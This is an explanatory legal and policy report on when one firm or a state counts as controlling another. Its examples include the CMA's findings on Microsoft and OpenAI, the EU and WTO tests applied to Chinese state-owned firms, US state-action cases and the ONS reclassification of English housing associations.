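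In January 2025 the two companies loosened this arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before buying elsewhere. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, under which an initial $100 billion was to be spent on infrastructure for OpenAI. But Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own products. The CMA thought even the loosened terms left Microsoft with a high degree of influence.

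The third source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI kept the right to use and sell its own technology, with several restrictions. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the firm apparently built its product using OpenAI's API instead. But when Apple wanted to put ChatGPT features into its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal.

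OpenAI had much more freedom over what to build. It decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, and told the CMA that it alone divided its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. Microsoft also pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, which competed directly for Microsoft's business customers. Of the five decisions that matter most at a lab, whom to sell to was therefore the one Microsoft most clearly influenced. It influenced what to build less directly, since OpenAI could choose a model freely but needed computing power to train it.

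The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but not the power to determine it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership and did not decide whether it harmed competition.

### The return of Sam Altman

The best evidence that Microsoft might have had more than influence over OpenAI came in November 2023. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down, and Microsoft publicly offered a job to anyone who wanted to come. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

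The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board. It heard about the proposed new directors through Altman, and its views on them were not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but found that Altman, the executives and the staff had each also played an important part.

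This seems right but incomplete. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible by giving them somewhere to go, but it would have made little difference if few of them had wanted to leave. Neither the offer nor the threat could have brought Altman back alone, and both may have been necessary. Microsoft's influence was therefore less than the ability to determine policy. Combined with the staff's threat, it was still enough to defeat the board on the choice of chief executive, perhaps the most important decision a board makes, even though the board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman.

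### How strong is the CMA's reasoning?

Timing mattered a good deal. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and relied particularly on recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing. It did not decide whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023 or 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's only computing supplier. *Open and shut?*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If they did, the investigation reduced Microsoft's influence even though the CMA never established that it could review the partnership.

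The CMA also relied on examples of OpenAI acting independently, and Macfarlanes expects such examples to be important in future cases. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that has control may choose not to use it. If Microsoft did not mind the Apple deal, the deal is little evidence of OpenAI's freedom. OpenAI's search for other computing suppliers is better evidence because it went against Microsoft's interests. But OpenAI needed Microsoft to amend the contract, which shows that OpenAI could bargain successfully with Microsoft, not that it could have acted without Microsoft's agreement.

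The CMA also sees no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. It describes influence as a spectrum and considers all the evidence together, without giving weights to particular facts. This lets it examine an unusual company such as OpenAI, where counting votes and board seats would have missed nearly all the relevant evidence. But it is hard to say what additional fact would have changed the result. Microsoft had to wait for the CMA's judgement because it had no limits to check its position against, like those the Federal Reserve sets for investors in banks.

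Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement either, because the CMA removed confidential passages from the published text at the companies' request. One sentence about evidence from before the 2023 agreements breaks off after "suggests that Microsoft". Several of the deletions concern pressure that Microsoft applied or could have applied, while many of OpenAI's independent acts, such as product launches and new investments, were public anyway. The published version may therefore make OpenAI look somewhat freer than the full evidence did, although the CMA had read the full evidence and still found no control.

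Some critics thought the CMA had yielded to political pressure. Law Society Gazette's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025) reports that the campaign group Foxglove called the CMA "defanged", citing a government call for regulators to help economic growth. The CMA was certainly under pressure from the government, to which Davis Polk's *CMA merger control* (2025), a law firm briefing from that October, attributes a series of changes in UK merger practice. Macfarlanes thinks the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review, but also that the facts appear to have supported its conclusion. The European Commission had already decided in 2024 that the partnership did not need a formal investigation. Political influence remains possible in a judgement this open, but there is no public evidence that it changed the result.

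The test may soon change. In January 2026 the UK government proposed a closed list of criteria for assessing material influence and de facto control. The Global Legal Post reported that the government confirmed the reforms in May and that legislation was expected to follow. The law firm A&O Shearman calls the material influence test "notoriously expansive", and Davis Polk found it broad and uncertain even after the CMA had clarified its guidance. A closed list would help investors much as Delaware's one-third floor does. The choice of criteria would matter a great deal, because a list confined to shares, votes and board seats would have missed most of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

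### Influence through supply

The CMA's two 2024 decisions on Anthropic help show when a supplier gains this kind of influence. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, although Google's position looked rather like Microsoft's at OpenAI on paper. Google owned non-voting shares in Anthropic, lent it money, supplied computing power and sold access to its models. It also had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

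The main difference was that Anthropic had alternatives to Google. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, several channels sold its models, and it continued to raise money from a range of investors. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests would not always match Google's. The supply and funding agreements did not require Google's consent for any particular course of action. The CMA also read internal documents and found that most of the contact between the companies was technical. It did not treat the lack of exclusivity as conclusive, since two suppliers could each have material influence over the same lab.

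Amazon, as the primary provider, would have been the harder case. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small, and the two companies' combined share of any UK market too low, for the authority to have jurisdiction. The decision is therefore not a finding that Amazon lacked influence. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon had a right to early notice of any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The full decision has a blank where this right would appear.

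Both decisions describe Anthropic as it was in 2024, and its computing commitments have since grown to roughly $900 billion. A supplier's influence over a lab depends on whether the lab could replace it before a shortage forced a change of plans, and whether the supplier could use the threat of a shortage to affect a strategic decision. A lab that buys a great deal from four suppliers may therefore be freer than one that buys much less from a single supplier, provided it can move its work between them.

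Such a relationship is less likely to count as control under EU law. The European Commission accepts that economic dependence can lead to control in exceptional circumstances, for example when very important long-term supply contracts are combined with "structural links" between the companies. It can also find joint control when a company with a majority owner depends heavily on a minority shareholder for money or know-how. The majority owner then cannot insist on its own strategy, because the business could not function without the minority shareholder. A supplier with no stake in the company would be much less likely to meet the EU test for control than the UK test for material influence.

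A state could hold similar leverage over a lab, without a share or a board seat, if it owned the data centres the lab needed or could decide whether the lab received chips. Such power would make it easy to deny the lab something, but harder to make the lab build a particular model. For that, the state would have to threaten to withhold the data centres or chips unless the lab agreed, and the lab would have to prefer agreeing to its alternatives.

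OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 separated Microsoft's ownership from its influence even more clearly. Microsoft exchanged a capped claim on profits for a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that the OpenAI Foundation kept control. A shareholder with a stake of that size would normally be able to block special resolutions in a UK company. At OpenAI, a Delaware company, the stake's effect depends on the shares' voting terms and the company's own rules. Microsoft is not a controlling stockholder under Delaware's statute because it has less than a third of the votes and cannot choose most of the board.

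Many of the contractual changes reduced Microsoft's leverage. OpenAI announced that Microsoft had lost its right of first refusal over computing supply, and that OpenAI could now serve US national security customers through its API on any cloud. It could also release "open weight" models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. This suggests that the older contracts restricted whom OpenAI could sell to and what it could publish.

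Even so, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and its API products stayed exclusive to Azure, although its other products could run elsewhere, according to w.media's *OpenAI formalizes path to for-profit recapitalization, updates partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models ran until 2032, and Fortune reports that this now included any that reached AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up some of its power over OpenAI's computing supply, its strongest source of pressure, although its shareholding alone would suggest that its power over the company had grown.

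## When does the law treat a firm as part of the state or as acting for it?

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was that of one company over another. When a government has such influence over a firm, the legal consequences can go further. If the firm sells its products cheaply, foreign countries may treat those sales as subsidies and tax goods made with the products. The state may be legally responsible to other states for what the firm did, and in the United States people may have constitutional rights against the firm that they would not have against an ordinary company.

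Some rules classify the whole firm, while others apply to a single act. For instance, a security company that runs a prison may act for the state when it disciplines an inmate but not when it orders the food.

### Independent power of decision

The European Commission reviews a merger only if the companies involved have enough turnover, and it normally counts the turnover of each company's whole group. Treating everything a state owns as one group would add the national railway's turnover to that of a small state-owned printing works. Under its Jurisdictional Notice, the Commission therefore adds together only firms that belong to the same economic unit with an "independent power of decision". A state-owned firm that does not coordinate with the state's other holdings is counted alone, while firms under one centre of commercial decision-making are counted together.

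The European Commission applied this rule in *Case M.7850* (2016), which concerned nuclear power in Britain, then an EU member. The French electricity company EDF planned to develop power stations at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell with China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN). CGN was to hold between 20% and 66.5% of each project, and the Commission found that the two companies would jointly control all three. It could review the deal if the parties' combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion and at least two of them each had more than €250 million in the EU. EDF's turnover was about €73 billion, but CGN said its own European turnover was below €250 million. The Commission's jurisdiction therefore depended on whether it should add the turnover of other Chinese state-owned firms to CGN's.

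CGN's main owner, with 90%, was Central SASAC, the Chinese government commission that supervises centrally held state firms. The European Commission took two criteria from its earlier cases:

- whether the firm decides its strategy, business plan and budget autonomously from the state;
- whether the state can coordinate the commercial conduct of its firms, either by imposing coordination or by facilitating it.

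On autonomy, CGN pointed to a 2008 Chinese law that separates government bodies from enterprises and bars intervention in the enterprises' legitimate business. Central SASAC had appointed seven of CGN's nine directors, but CGN said its articles let Central SASAC remove them only for improper or unlawful conduct. On coordination, CGN said it shared no directors with Central SASAC and that its confidentiality policy barred it from exchanging confidential information with other state-owned firms.

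The Commission thought the law's principle of non-intervention was too broad to outweigh more specific rules. The law also let Central SASAC appoint and remove senior managers, assess them every year, decide their rewards and punishments, and take part in major decisions. Separate measures from 2003 required firms like CGN to submit annual investment plans and report any project they added later. The Commission concluded that Central SASAC could interfere with strategic investment decisions even without shared directors.

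As evidence of coordination, the Commission relied mainly on the nuclear companies' recent conduct. In January 2014 CGN, China National Nuclear Corporation and others had formed an alliance, which the World Nuclear Association described as directed by the government and designed to eliminate "detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets". CGN and China National Nuclear Corporation had also agreed to develop and market a reactor together.

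The Commission therefore added together the turnover of all the energy firms under Central SASAC. The chemical company ChemChina counted as an energy firm because it owned several oil refineries, and adding its EU turnover of more than €250 million was enough to pass the threshold. So CGN needed approval for a nuclear project partly because of the sales of a company that was not involved in it. The Commission then cleared the deal. It did not have to consider the same question for EDF, which the French state largely owned, because EDF's own turnover was high enough.

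This is a fairly low standard for finding that a firm lacks independence. A firm can have to submit an investment plan without needing approval for it, and in Fama and Jensen's terms much of Central SASAC's role was monitoring. Its power over senior managers is stronger evidence. The published decision does not name an investment that Central SASAC forced on CGN or forbade. But a mistaken finding would have had little effect, since the immediate result was only a duty to notify the deal.

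The law firm Gide's client alert *EU Extends Merger Control Requirement for Chinese SOEs* (2016) describes the decision as the first to treat Chinese state-owned firms in one sector as a single undertaking. This treatment may also help those firms. Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* points out that if they form one unit, mergers and restrictive agreements among them might escape EU competition law, as arrangements within a private group do. The legal scholar Václav Šmejkal would avoid this by interpreting the economic unit differently when the Commission reviews mergers than when it investigates the firms' dealings with each other.

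### A state acting as a public authority

Central SASAC's powers over CGN came from ownership. Governments also have power over firms as lawmakers and regulators. Under the European Commission's notice, a state's powers as a public authority do not amount to control if they are limited to protecting the public interest and have "neither the aim nor the effect" of giving the state decisive influence over the firm.

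The reference to effect prevents a state from relying on good intentions alone. A regulator's power to block any AI model that fails a published safety test would probably fall within the exception, because the lab still chooses which models to build and whom to sell them to. If the regulator also had to approve the lab's research plan every year, its aim might still be public safety, but the effect would be close to that of an investor's veto over the business plan. The exception would then be much harder to apply, although the Commission would still have to find that the regulator had decisive influence.

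### Public bodies in trade law

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, a country can charge an extra import duty, called a countervailing duty, on subsidised imports. The subsidy must come from "a government or any public body", or from a private body that the government has entrusted or directed to provide it. If a state-owned steelmaker sells cheap steel to a pipe factory, the country importing the pipes may therefore need to show that the steelmaker is a public body.

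In four investigations into Chinese pipes, woven sacks and tyres, the US Commerce Department had to decide whether suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals were public bodies. In some earlier cases it had considered five factors: government ownership, government presence on the board, government control over activities, pursuit of government policies, and creation by statute. This time it considered only ownership, and it classified the suppliers as public bodies because the Chinese government held most of their shares. A WTO panel upheld the decisions and defined a public body as "any entity controlled by a government".

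The WTO Appellate Body (2011) reversed the panel and held that a public body is one that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority", which government control alone does not establish. A majority shareholding does not even prove "meaningful control" over the firm's conduct. But a statute need not expressly grant the authority. An investigator may infer that the firm exercises governmental authority if there are many formal signs of government control and evidence that the government has used that control in a meaningful way.

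China's state-owned banks, which had lent to tyre makers, met this test. Commerce had evidence that the state owned nearly the whole banking sector, that the government appointed the banks' chief executives, and that a banking law required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". The WTO Appellate Body found this evidence sufficient to support Commerce's finding, but did not say whether it would have reached the same conclusion itself. Commerce had not collected the evidence it needed on the steel and rubber suppliers, but the Appellate Body did not find that they were private.

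The United States still rejects this interpretation. In the original dispute, it argued that a public body is any entity the government owns or controls, and that Commerce could give priority to evidence of majority ownership. It now puts more weight on the ability to control, as in the *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2026), which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) submitted in a dispute over EU duties on Chinese electric cars. USTR argues that a firm the government can control transfers the public's resources when it provides something of value. It adds that the words "or any public body" would be redundant if a public body had to perform government functions.

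This objection is reasonable in a law about subsidies, because a government can give away public money through a steelmaker it owns, whether or not the steelmaker has any public powers. But the government's ability to control the steelmaker does not show that it caused a particular sale, since the company might be selling cheaply to clear excess steel. The WTO Appellate Body also had an answer to the worry that governments would evade the rules through nominally private firms, because the agreement separately covers private bodies that a government entrusts or directs.

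That separate provision is more relevant when a state owns no shares in a firm. DFAT's *Australia's Executive Summary* (2026), a submission by Australia's foreign ministry in the electric-car dispute, cites earlier rulings that direction covers more than formal commands. Government "guidance" can sometimes be enough. Investigators will often have to rely on circumstantial evidence, but they must still connect the government to the support the firm provided.

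Classifying a firm as a public body has a broader effect. Third World Network reports a later ruling that such a firm's conduct is directly attributable to the state for this purpose, without proof that each act served a governmental function. In 2019, one member of the WTO Appellate Body thought the criteria for finding a public body needed clarifying. Commerce had found them hard to satisfy. USTR's *Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China* reports that a panel in 2014 faulted Commerce's public-body findings in 12 investigations.

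The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the EU, Japan and the United States jointly rejected the requirement of governmental authority, but USTR notes that the EU now appears to accept it in defending its car duties. The WTO has no working court of appeal. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that China was disappointed that the United States had appealed another ruling to the "non-functioning" Appellate Body.

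### Effective control and overall control

The WTO Appellate Body found support for its interpretation in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. These articles set out when a state must answer for a breach of international law. Article 5 covers a firm "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority", if it was acting in that capacity at the time. The official commentary gives the examples of private prison guards and of airlines with powers over immigration control. According to the commentary, the extent of state ownership is not decisive.

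Article 8 covers people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Under it, a state may be responsible for a company's actions if it uses its ownership to achieve a particular result, but not merely because it owns the company. If a ministry used its majority stake to make an oil company seize a foreign competitor's equipment, the seizure could count as the state's act, but the company's ordinary drilling would not.

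International judges have disagreed about how much control is necessary, mainly in cases about armed groups. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained, equipped and supplied. The Court held that the abuses would not count as American acts even if the United States had played a decisive part in supporting the rebels, choosing their targets and planning their operations as a whole. To be responsible for the abuses, the United States had to have had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels.

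The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a broader test in 1999. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the laws of war that applied depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army had acted for Yugoslavia. The appeal judges held that "overall control" by the state is enough for an organised, hierarchical group. Beyond providing money and equipment, the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, but it need not order particular acts. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions.

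The International Court of Justice returned to the issue in 2007 in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. It accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for deciding whether a conflict was international, but rejected it for state responsibility because it would make states responsible for conduct too loosely connected to them. Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had given instructions for the genocide or had effective control over the operations in which it took place, and the Court found neither. It instead held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it. A group that depends completely on a state can also count as one of the state's organs, but the Court said this must be exceptional.

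The choice of test would matter for a company too, although the *Tadić* judges had in mind groups with a military command. Suppose a government funds most of an AI lab's research, helps plan it, and meets the executives every week, and the lab then breaks into a foreign ministry's computers. Under the overall control test, the government's part in planning the research might be enough for the law to treat the break-in as the government's own act. Under the effective control test, the foreign state would have to prove that the government ordered or directed the break-in. Tribunals that hear investors' claims against states have generally used effective control, the stricter test. It protects a state from responsibility for groups that it supports but cannot restrain, but it also gives officials a reason to keep their instructions vague or unwritten.

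### Amtrak, nursing homes and insurers

The US Constitution mainly restricts government, so a private company can normally refuse to display someone's political views without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That protection applies if the company is part of the government or if the government is responsible for the company's decision.

In *Lebron v. Amtrak* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, even though the statute that set it up declared that it was not a government agency. The artist Michael Lebron had arranged to use a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a satire of the Coors brewing family's politics, and Amtrak refused to show it. The Court held that Congress's declaration could not settle Lebron's constitutional rights. Amtrak was part of the government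 for this purpose because the government had created it by special law, had done so to further governmental objectives, and had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors (the president appointed six of the nine at the time).

The right to choose most of the board is therefore not enough to make a company part of the state, though it is enough for control under Delaware's statute. If a government bought into an existing AI lab and gained that right, the lab would probably remain private under *Lebron*, because the government had not created it. The Court also distinguished Amtrak from companies that the government controls only temporarily, which would matter in a bailout. Lebron himself won only a partial victory, because an appeals court later upheld Amtrak's refusal.

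If a company is private, the courts look at the specific decision being challenged. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing-home patients in New York challenged their transfer to less intensive care without adequate notice or a hearing. The state licensed and subsidised the homes, regulated them in detail, and paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of the patients. The Supreme Court still held that the transfers were private decisions, because they depended on medical judgements under professional standards that the state had not set. A government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or given such "significant encouragement", open or covert, that the law must treat the choice as its own; approving the decision or going along with it is not enough.

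Encouragement can also be informal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's in a private meeting that she would be less interested in pursuing its breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to shun it, but they may not coerce companies in order to punish or suppress its speech, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. In assessing coercion, the Court considered Vullo's authority over Lloyd's, her words and tone, whether Lloyd's took them as a threat, and whether they referred to adverse consequences.

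*Vullo* is limited evidence of state control over a company. The patients in *Blum* wanted to hold the state responsible for the homes' decisions, so they had to show that those decisions were the state's. The NRA sued Vullo for her own conduct, and the Court did not hold that Lloyd's had become part of the government or acted for it. The rule also applies to attempts, so an official can break it by threatening a company even if the company refuses to comply.

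It can be difficult to prove that government pressure changed what a company did, because the evidence often looks the same when the company wanted to do it anyway. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a case about federal officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts. The companies had their own policies and reasons for removing such material, and the plaintiffs had not shown enough of a link between the officials' requests and the removals that affected them.

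### Can regulation alone be enough?

Regulation here means laws, licences and inspections that apply to a firm in which the state has no stake.

| Test | What it requires | Can regulation alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU merger law, independence | A state-owned firm that lacks an independent power of decision | No |
| EU merger law, public authority | Powers whose aim or effect is to give the state decisive influence | Only if the rules go that far into the firm's strategy |
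| WTO, public body | Governmental authority, which an investigator may infer from meaningful control | Not normally, but a law that gives the firm a governmental task is strong evidence |
| WTO, private body | Entrustment or direction to provide the support | Yes, if a rule requires the firm to provide it |
| Article 5 | Public powers that the firm holds by law and was using at the time | Only if the law grants such powers |
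| Article 8 | Instructions, direction or effective control over the conduct | Only if it amounts to an instruction to carry out that conduct |
| *Lebron* | Creation by special law, governmental objectives, and permanent power to appoint most directors | No |
| *Blum* | Coercion or significant encouragement of the particular decision | Yes, if the rules dictate or strongly encourage it |
| *Vullo* | Coercion by an official to punish or suppress speech | No, the official must use regulatory power as a threat or inducement |

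Ordinary regulation is not enough under any of these tests, even when it is detailed and expensive to follow. A rule about one specific act can be enough for that act. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents, and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's limits on government searches applied even to the optional tests, because regulators had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that they wanted it, and claimed a right to receive some of the results. The railways were still private companies in the rest of their business.

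Similarly, if a government required an AI lab to search users' conversations, it could become responsible for the search without the lab becoming part of the state. But if the government forbids the lab to release a model, the prohibition is the government's own act, so there is no need to ask whether the lab acted for the state. The rules on attribution therefore help little in measuring a government's power to forbid, which is often its strongest power over a company it does not own.

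## When do national statisticians count a private body as public?

The statisticians who compile the national accounts, the official statistics on a country's economy, have to place every company and non-profit in the public or the private sector according to who controls it. A power to forbid can count heavily as control. In October 2015 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved England's housing associations into the public sector because of the state's legal powers over them, although nobody had bought or nationalised them.

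The classification matters because a public body's debt counts as public debt. Suppose a non-profit borrows £100 million to build homes. The loan counts as public debt only if the state controls the non-profit, in which case the whole amount counts, even if the government never promised to repay it. Without a test of control, a government could make its debt look smaller by getting nominally independent bodies to borrow on its behalf.

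Under the EU's version of the rules (European Union, 2013), statisticians check first whether the body is a separate unit, then whether the government controls it, and then whether it sells at prices that really affect supply and demand. To pass the last test, its sales must normally cover at least half of its production costs over several years. Statisticians classify a controlled body that passes as a public corporation and one that fails as part of the government.

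### Eight indicators of control

The United Nations' System of National Accounts (SNA), the worldwide rulebook, defines control of a company as the ability to determine its "general corporate policy", meaning the main financial and operating policies behind its strategy. A government can have this ability without running the company from day to day. The table lists the eight indicators of control in the UN Statistics Division's *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, a draft of the latest revision.

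| Indicator | Is it enough alone? |
|---|---|
| A majority of the votes | Normally |
| Power to appoint or remove most of the board | Probably; even a veto over appointments can count if it affects who is chosen |
| Power to appoint or remove key staff, such as the chief executive | It may be decisive if the government's control of the board is weak |
| A majority on key committees | It can be, if those committees determine the main policies |
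| A golden share or an option to buy shares | Not in itself; it depends on the powers it gives and whether the conditions for using them exist |
| Regulation | Only if it is so tight that it effectively dictates how the company does business |
| A dominant public customer | Only if the company sells everything to the public sector, and more clearly if it could not choose other customers |
| Conditions on government loans or guarantees | Possibly, if they are stricter than a bank would impose on a healthy company, or if nobody else would lend |

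Any one of the indicators could be enough to establish control, and several that are inconclusive separately may establish it together. According to the rulebook, this takes judgement, and statisticians should judge similar cases alike. In practice, a majority of the votes or of the board is usually enough, while the last four indicators need closer study of what the government can actually make the company do.

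The dominant-customer indicator is hard to meet. A shipyard that sells only to the navy may have little choice about what it builds. But if it also sells a few ferries to private firms, statisticians would usually treat it as making its own decisions, even if the navy provides 90% of its revenue. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, presumes that an investor with 5% of a bank's votes controls the bank if the investor also provides 10% of its revenue. The SNA's threshold is higher because buying a lot from a company does not in itself determine the company's policy. The evidence of control is stronger if the public sector has prevented the company from taking other customers, because the company then cannot reduce its dependence.

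An option to buy shares counts only if using it would let the government determine the company's policy. Even if Intel sold most of its foundry business and the US government could use its warrants, its stake would rise to roughly 14%, so the warrants would probably not meet this indicator.

The 2025 revision changed little about the test for control. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted it on 10 June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025), and it keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition (United Nations, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). The draft chapter retains the eight indicators. It also explains that statisticians in practice look for more than half of the votes when the investor is private, but may use the whole list when it is a government. A private shareholder with 45% of the votes and a compliant board would therefore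 not control a company for statistical purposes, while a government with no shares might. The ONS was still working from the 2008 edition and the EU rules in June 2025.

### Where regulation becomes control

Every company has to obey laws, so the regulation indicator can't count every law as a sign of control. Under the SNA, a government does not control a company just because it applies laws that cover all companies or a whole industry. The EU rules call such general regulation "irrelevant" to whether a government controls a particular non-profit. A regulator can even set prices for a privatised water company without controlling it.

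The exception is regulation tight enough to dictate how a company does its business. The SNA sets no numerical threshold for this, but it suggests that a company that chooses to enter or stay in a heavily regulated industry is not under the government's control. This argument is reasonable for a bank that could close its insurance arm, but much weaker for a water company, which cannot move its pipes elsewhere.

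A government can control a company's policy without controlling its experts' judgements. The SNA's example is a company that certifies aircraft as safe to fly. The government may set the criteria, which are part of the company's policy, while the company's engineers decide whether each aircraft meets them. The company could still be public if officials controlled the budget and the criteria but left those decisions to the engineers.

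### England's housing associations

Housing associations provide social housing, mostly for rent. Most are non-profits, which have a separate list of five indicators under the rules: the appointment of officers, other provisions in the body's governing documents or laws, contracts with the government, the share of its money that comes from the government, and the financial risk the government bears. Government funding alone does not establish control if the body can still largely determine its own policy.

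The ONS had reviewed England's housing associations in 2003 and still recorded them as private in 2015. That July, the ONS decided to review them again after media attention and discussions with the Treasury, according to *Office for National Statistics classification review of housing associations in England* (2015), a briefing by Community Housing Cymru, the Welsh associations' trade body. The government was then planning to give associations' tenants a right to buy their homes, but the ONS considered only the law already in force.

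In ONS's *Classification announcement* (2015), published on 30 October, it gave five reasons for finding public control, all of them powers under the Housing and Regeneration Act 2008. The state could

- refuse consent to sales of social housing, or set conditions on them;
- direct how an association used the proceeds;
- refuse consent to sales of homes after an association had left the official register;
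- refuse consent to an association's voluntary winding-up, dissolution or restructuring;
- appoint managers and officers to an association.

The Homes and Communities Agency, the regulator, held these powers, so the ONS also had to establish that the agency belonged to central government. Its main evidence was that ministers could appoint and remove the agency's whole board and approved all its funding. The ONS found that the associations charged market prices in the statistical sense, so it classified them as public corporations. It estimated, very roughly, that this would add £60 billion to public sector net debt. The OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, confirmed that the associations' debt would enter the headline measure.

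All five powers covered every registered association, as general regulation does, and the announcement does not explain why they counted when general regulation does not. The most likely reason is that the regulator used them case by case. An association can plan its sales around a law that lets landlords sell only empty homes, but if each sale needs consent, an official takes part in the decision and the state has the power that Fama and Jensen call ratification. The power to appoint managers goes further, because it lets the state change who runs a particular association.

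In 2015 the government also required associations to cut their rents by 1% a year for four years. The barrister Emma Dring, in Cornerstone Barristers' *Reducing Regulations of Social Housing*, argues that this could reasonably be seen as just as strong a sign of public status as some of the powers on the list. For an association that depends on rent, the cut probably mattered more than a veto over winding-up, since most would never need to wind up. But the cut applied to the whole sector, and under the SNA a regulator can set prices without taking control. The ONS did not decide the point because it had limited its review to the 2008 act.

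Several of the five powers would count for little under other tests. The European Commission treats an investor's veto over winding-up as normal protection, and accountants disregard it as a protective right. For a non-profit, however, the SNA lists the need for government approval to dissolve or change the constitution as possible evidence of control. The difference makes some sense because a non-profit has no shareholders who could sell it or replace its board, so its main way of escaping a government's influence is to rewrite its own rules or close. The requirement for consent to sales also applied to much more than exceptional events, since buying, building and selling homes is much of what a housing association does.

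### The powers that Parliament removed

The government wanted the debt off its books, and the announcement had in effect given it a list of what to repeal. The *Housing and Planning Act 2016* removed the sections on consent to sales from 6 April 2017. As Cornerstone Barristers describe the package, it

- replaced consent to sales with a duty to notify the regulator;
- did the same for restructuring, winding-up and changes to an association's rules or articles;
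- abolished the ring-fenced fund through which the regulator directed the use of sale proceeds;
- limited the power to appoint officers to cases where an association needed them to comply with the law.

Local councils still had influence over some housing associations. Many associations had taken over council homes, and in return some councils could nominate board members or vote as members of the association. A minister told the House of Lords that this influence had not been among the ONS's reasons for classifying associations as public in 2015, but that it could jeopardise their return to the private sector. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Regulation of Social Housing (Influence of Local Authorities)* (2017) sets out the remedy. Councils could nominate at most 24% of a board, and they lost their votes as members, including "golden shares"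 that could block changes to the constitution. No association could require a majority of more than 75% to pass a decision.

The department explained that a power to block decisions might count as control, so it chose the two percentages to prevent a council's nominees from having that power. On a board of 25, for example, a council could nominate six people. The other 19 would have 76% of the votes, enough to pass anything without the council's nominees. Organisations that councils had set up to manage council housing were exempt because the ONS already counted them as public.

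The government checked in advance whether this would be enough. Social Housing's *English housing associations and their £63.5bn of debt provisionally reclassified* (2017) reports that the Treasury had asked the ONS for a provisional view, and ONS (2017) confirms that the ONS sent one on 31 August. Ministers laid the regulations on councils before the House of Commons two weeks later, on 14 September, as Hansard's *Draft Regulation of Social Housing (Influence of Local Authorities) (England) Regulations 2017* (2017) shows. The regulations came into force on 16 November, and the ONS moved the associations back to the private sector from the same day. Wales used the same method. Welsh Government's *Regulation of Registered Social Landlords (Wales) Act 2018 Explanatory Memorandum* (2019) says that the act would amend or remove the powers that the ONS had treated as control.

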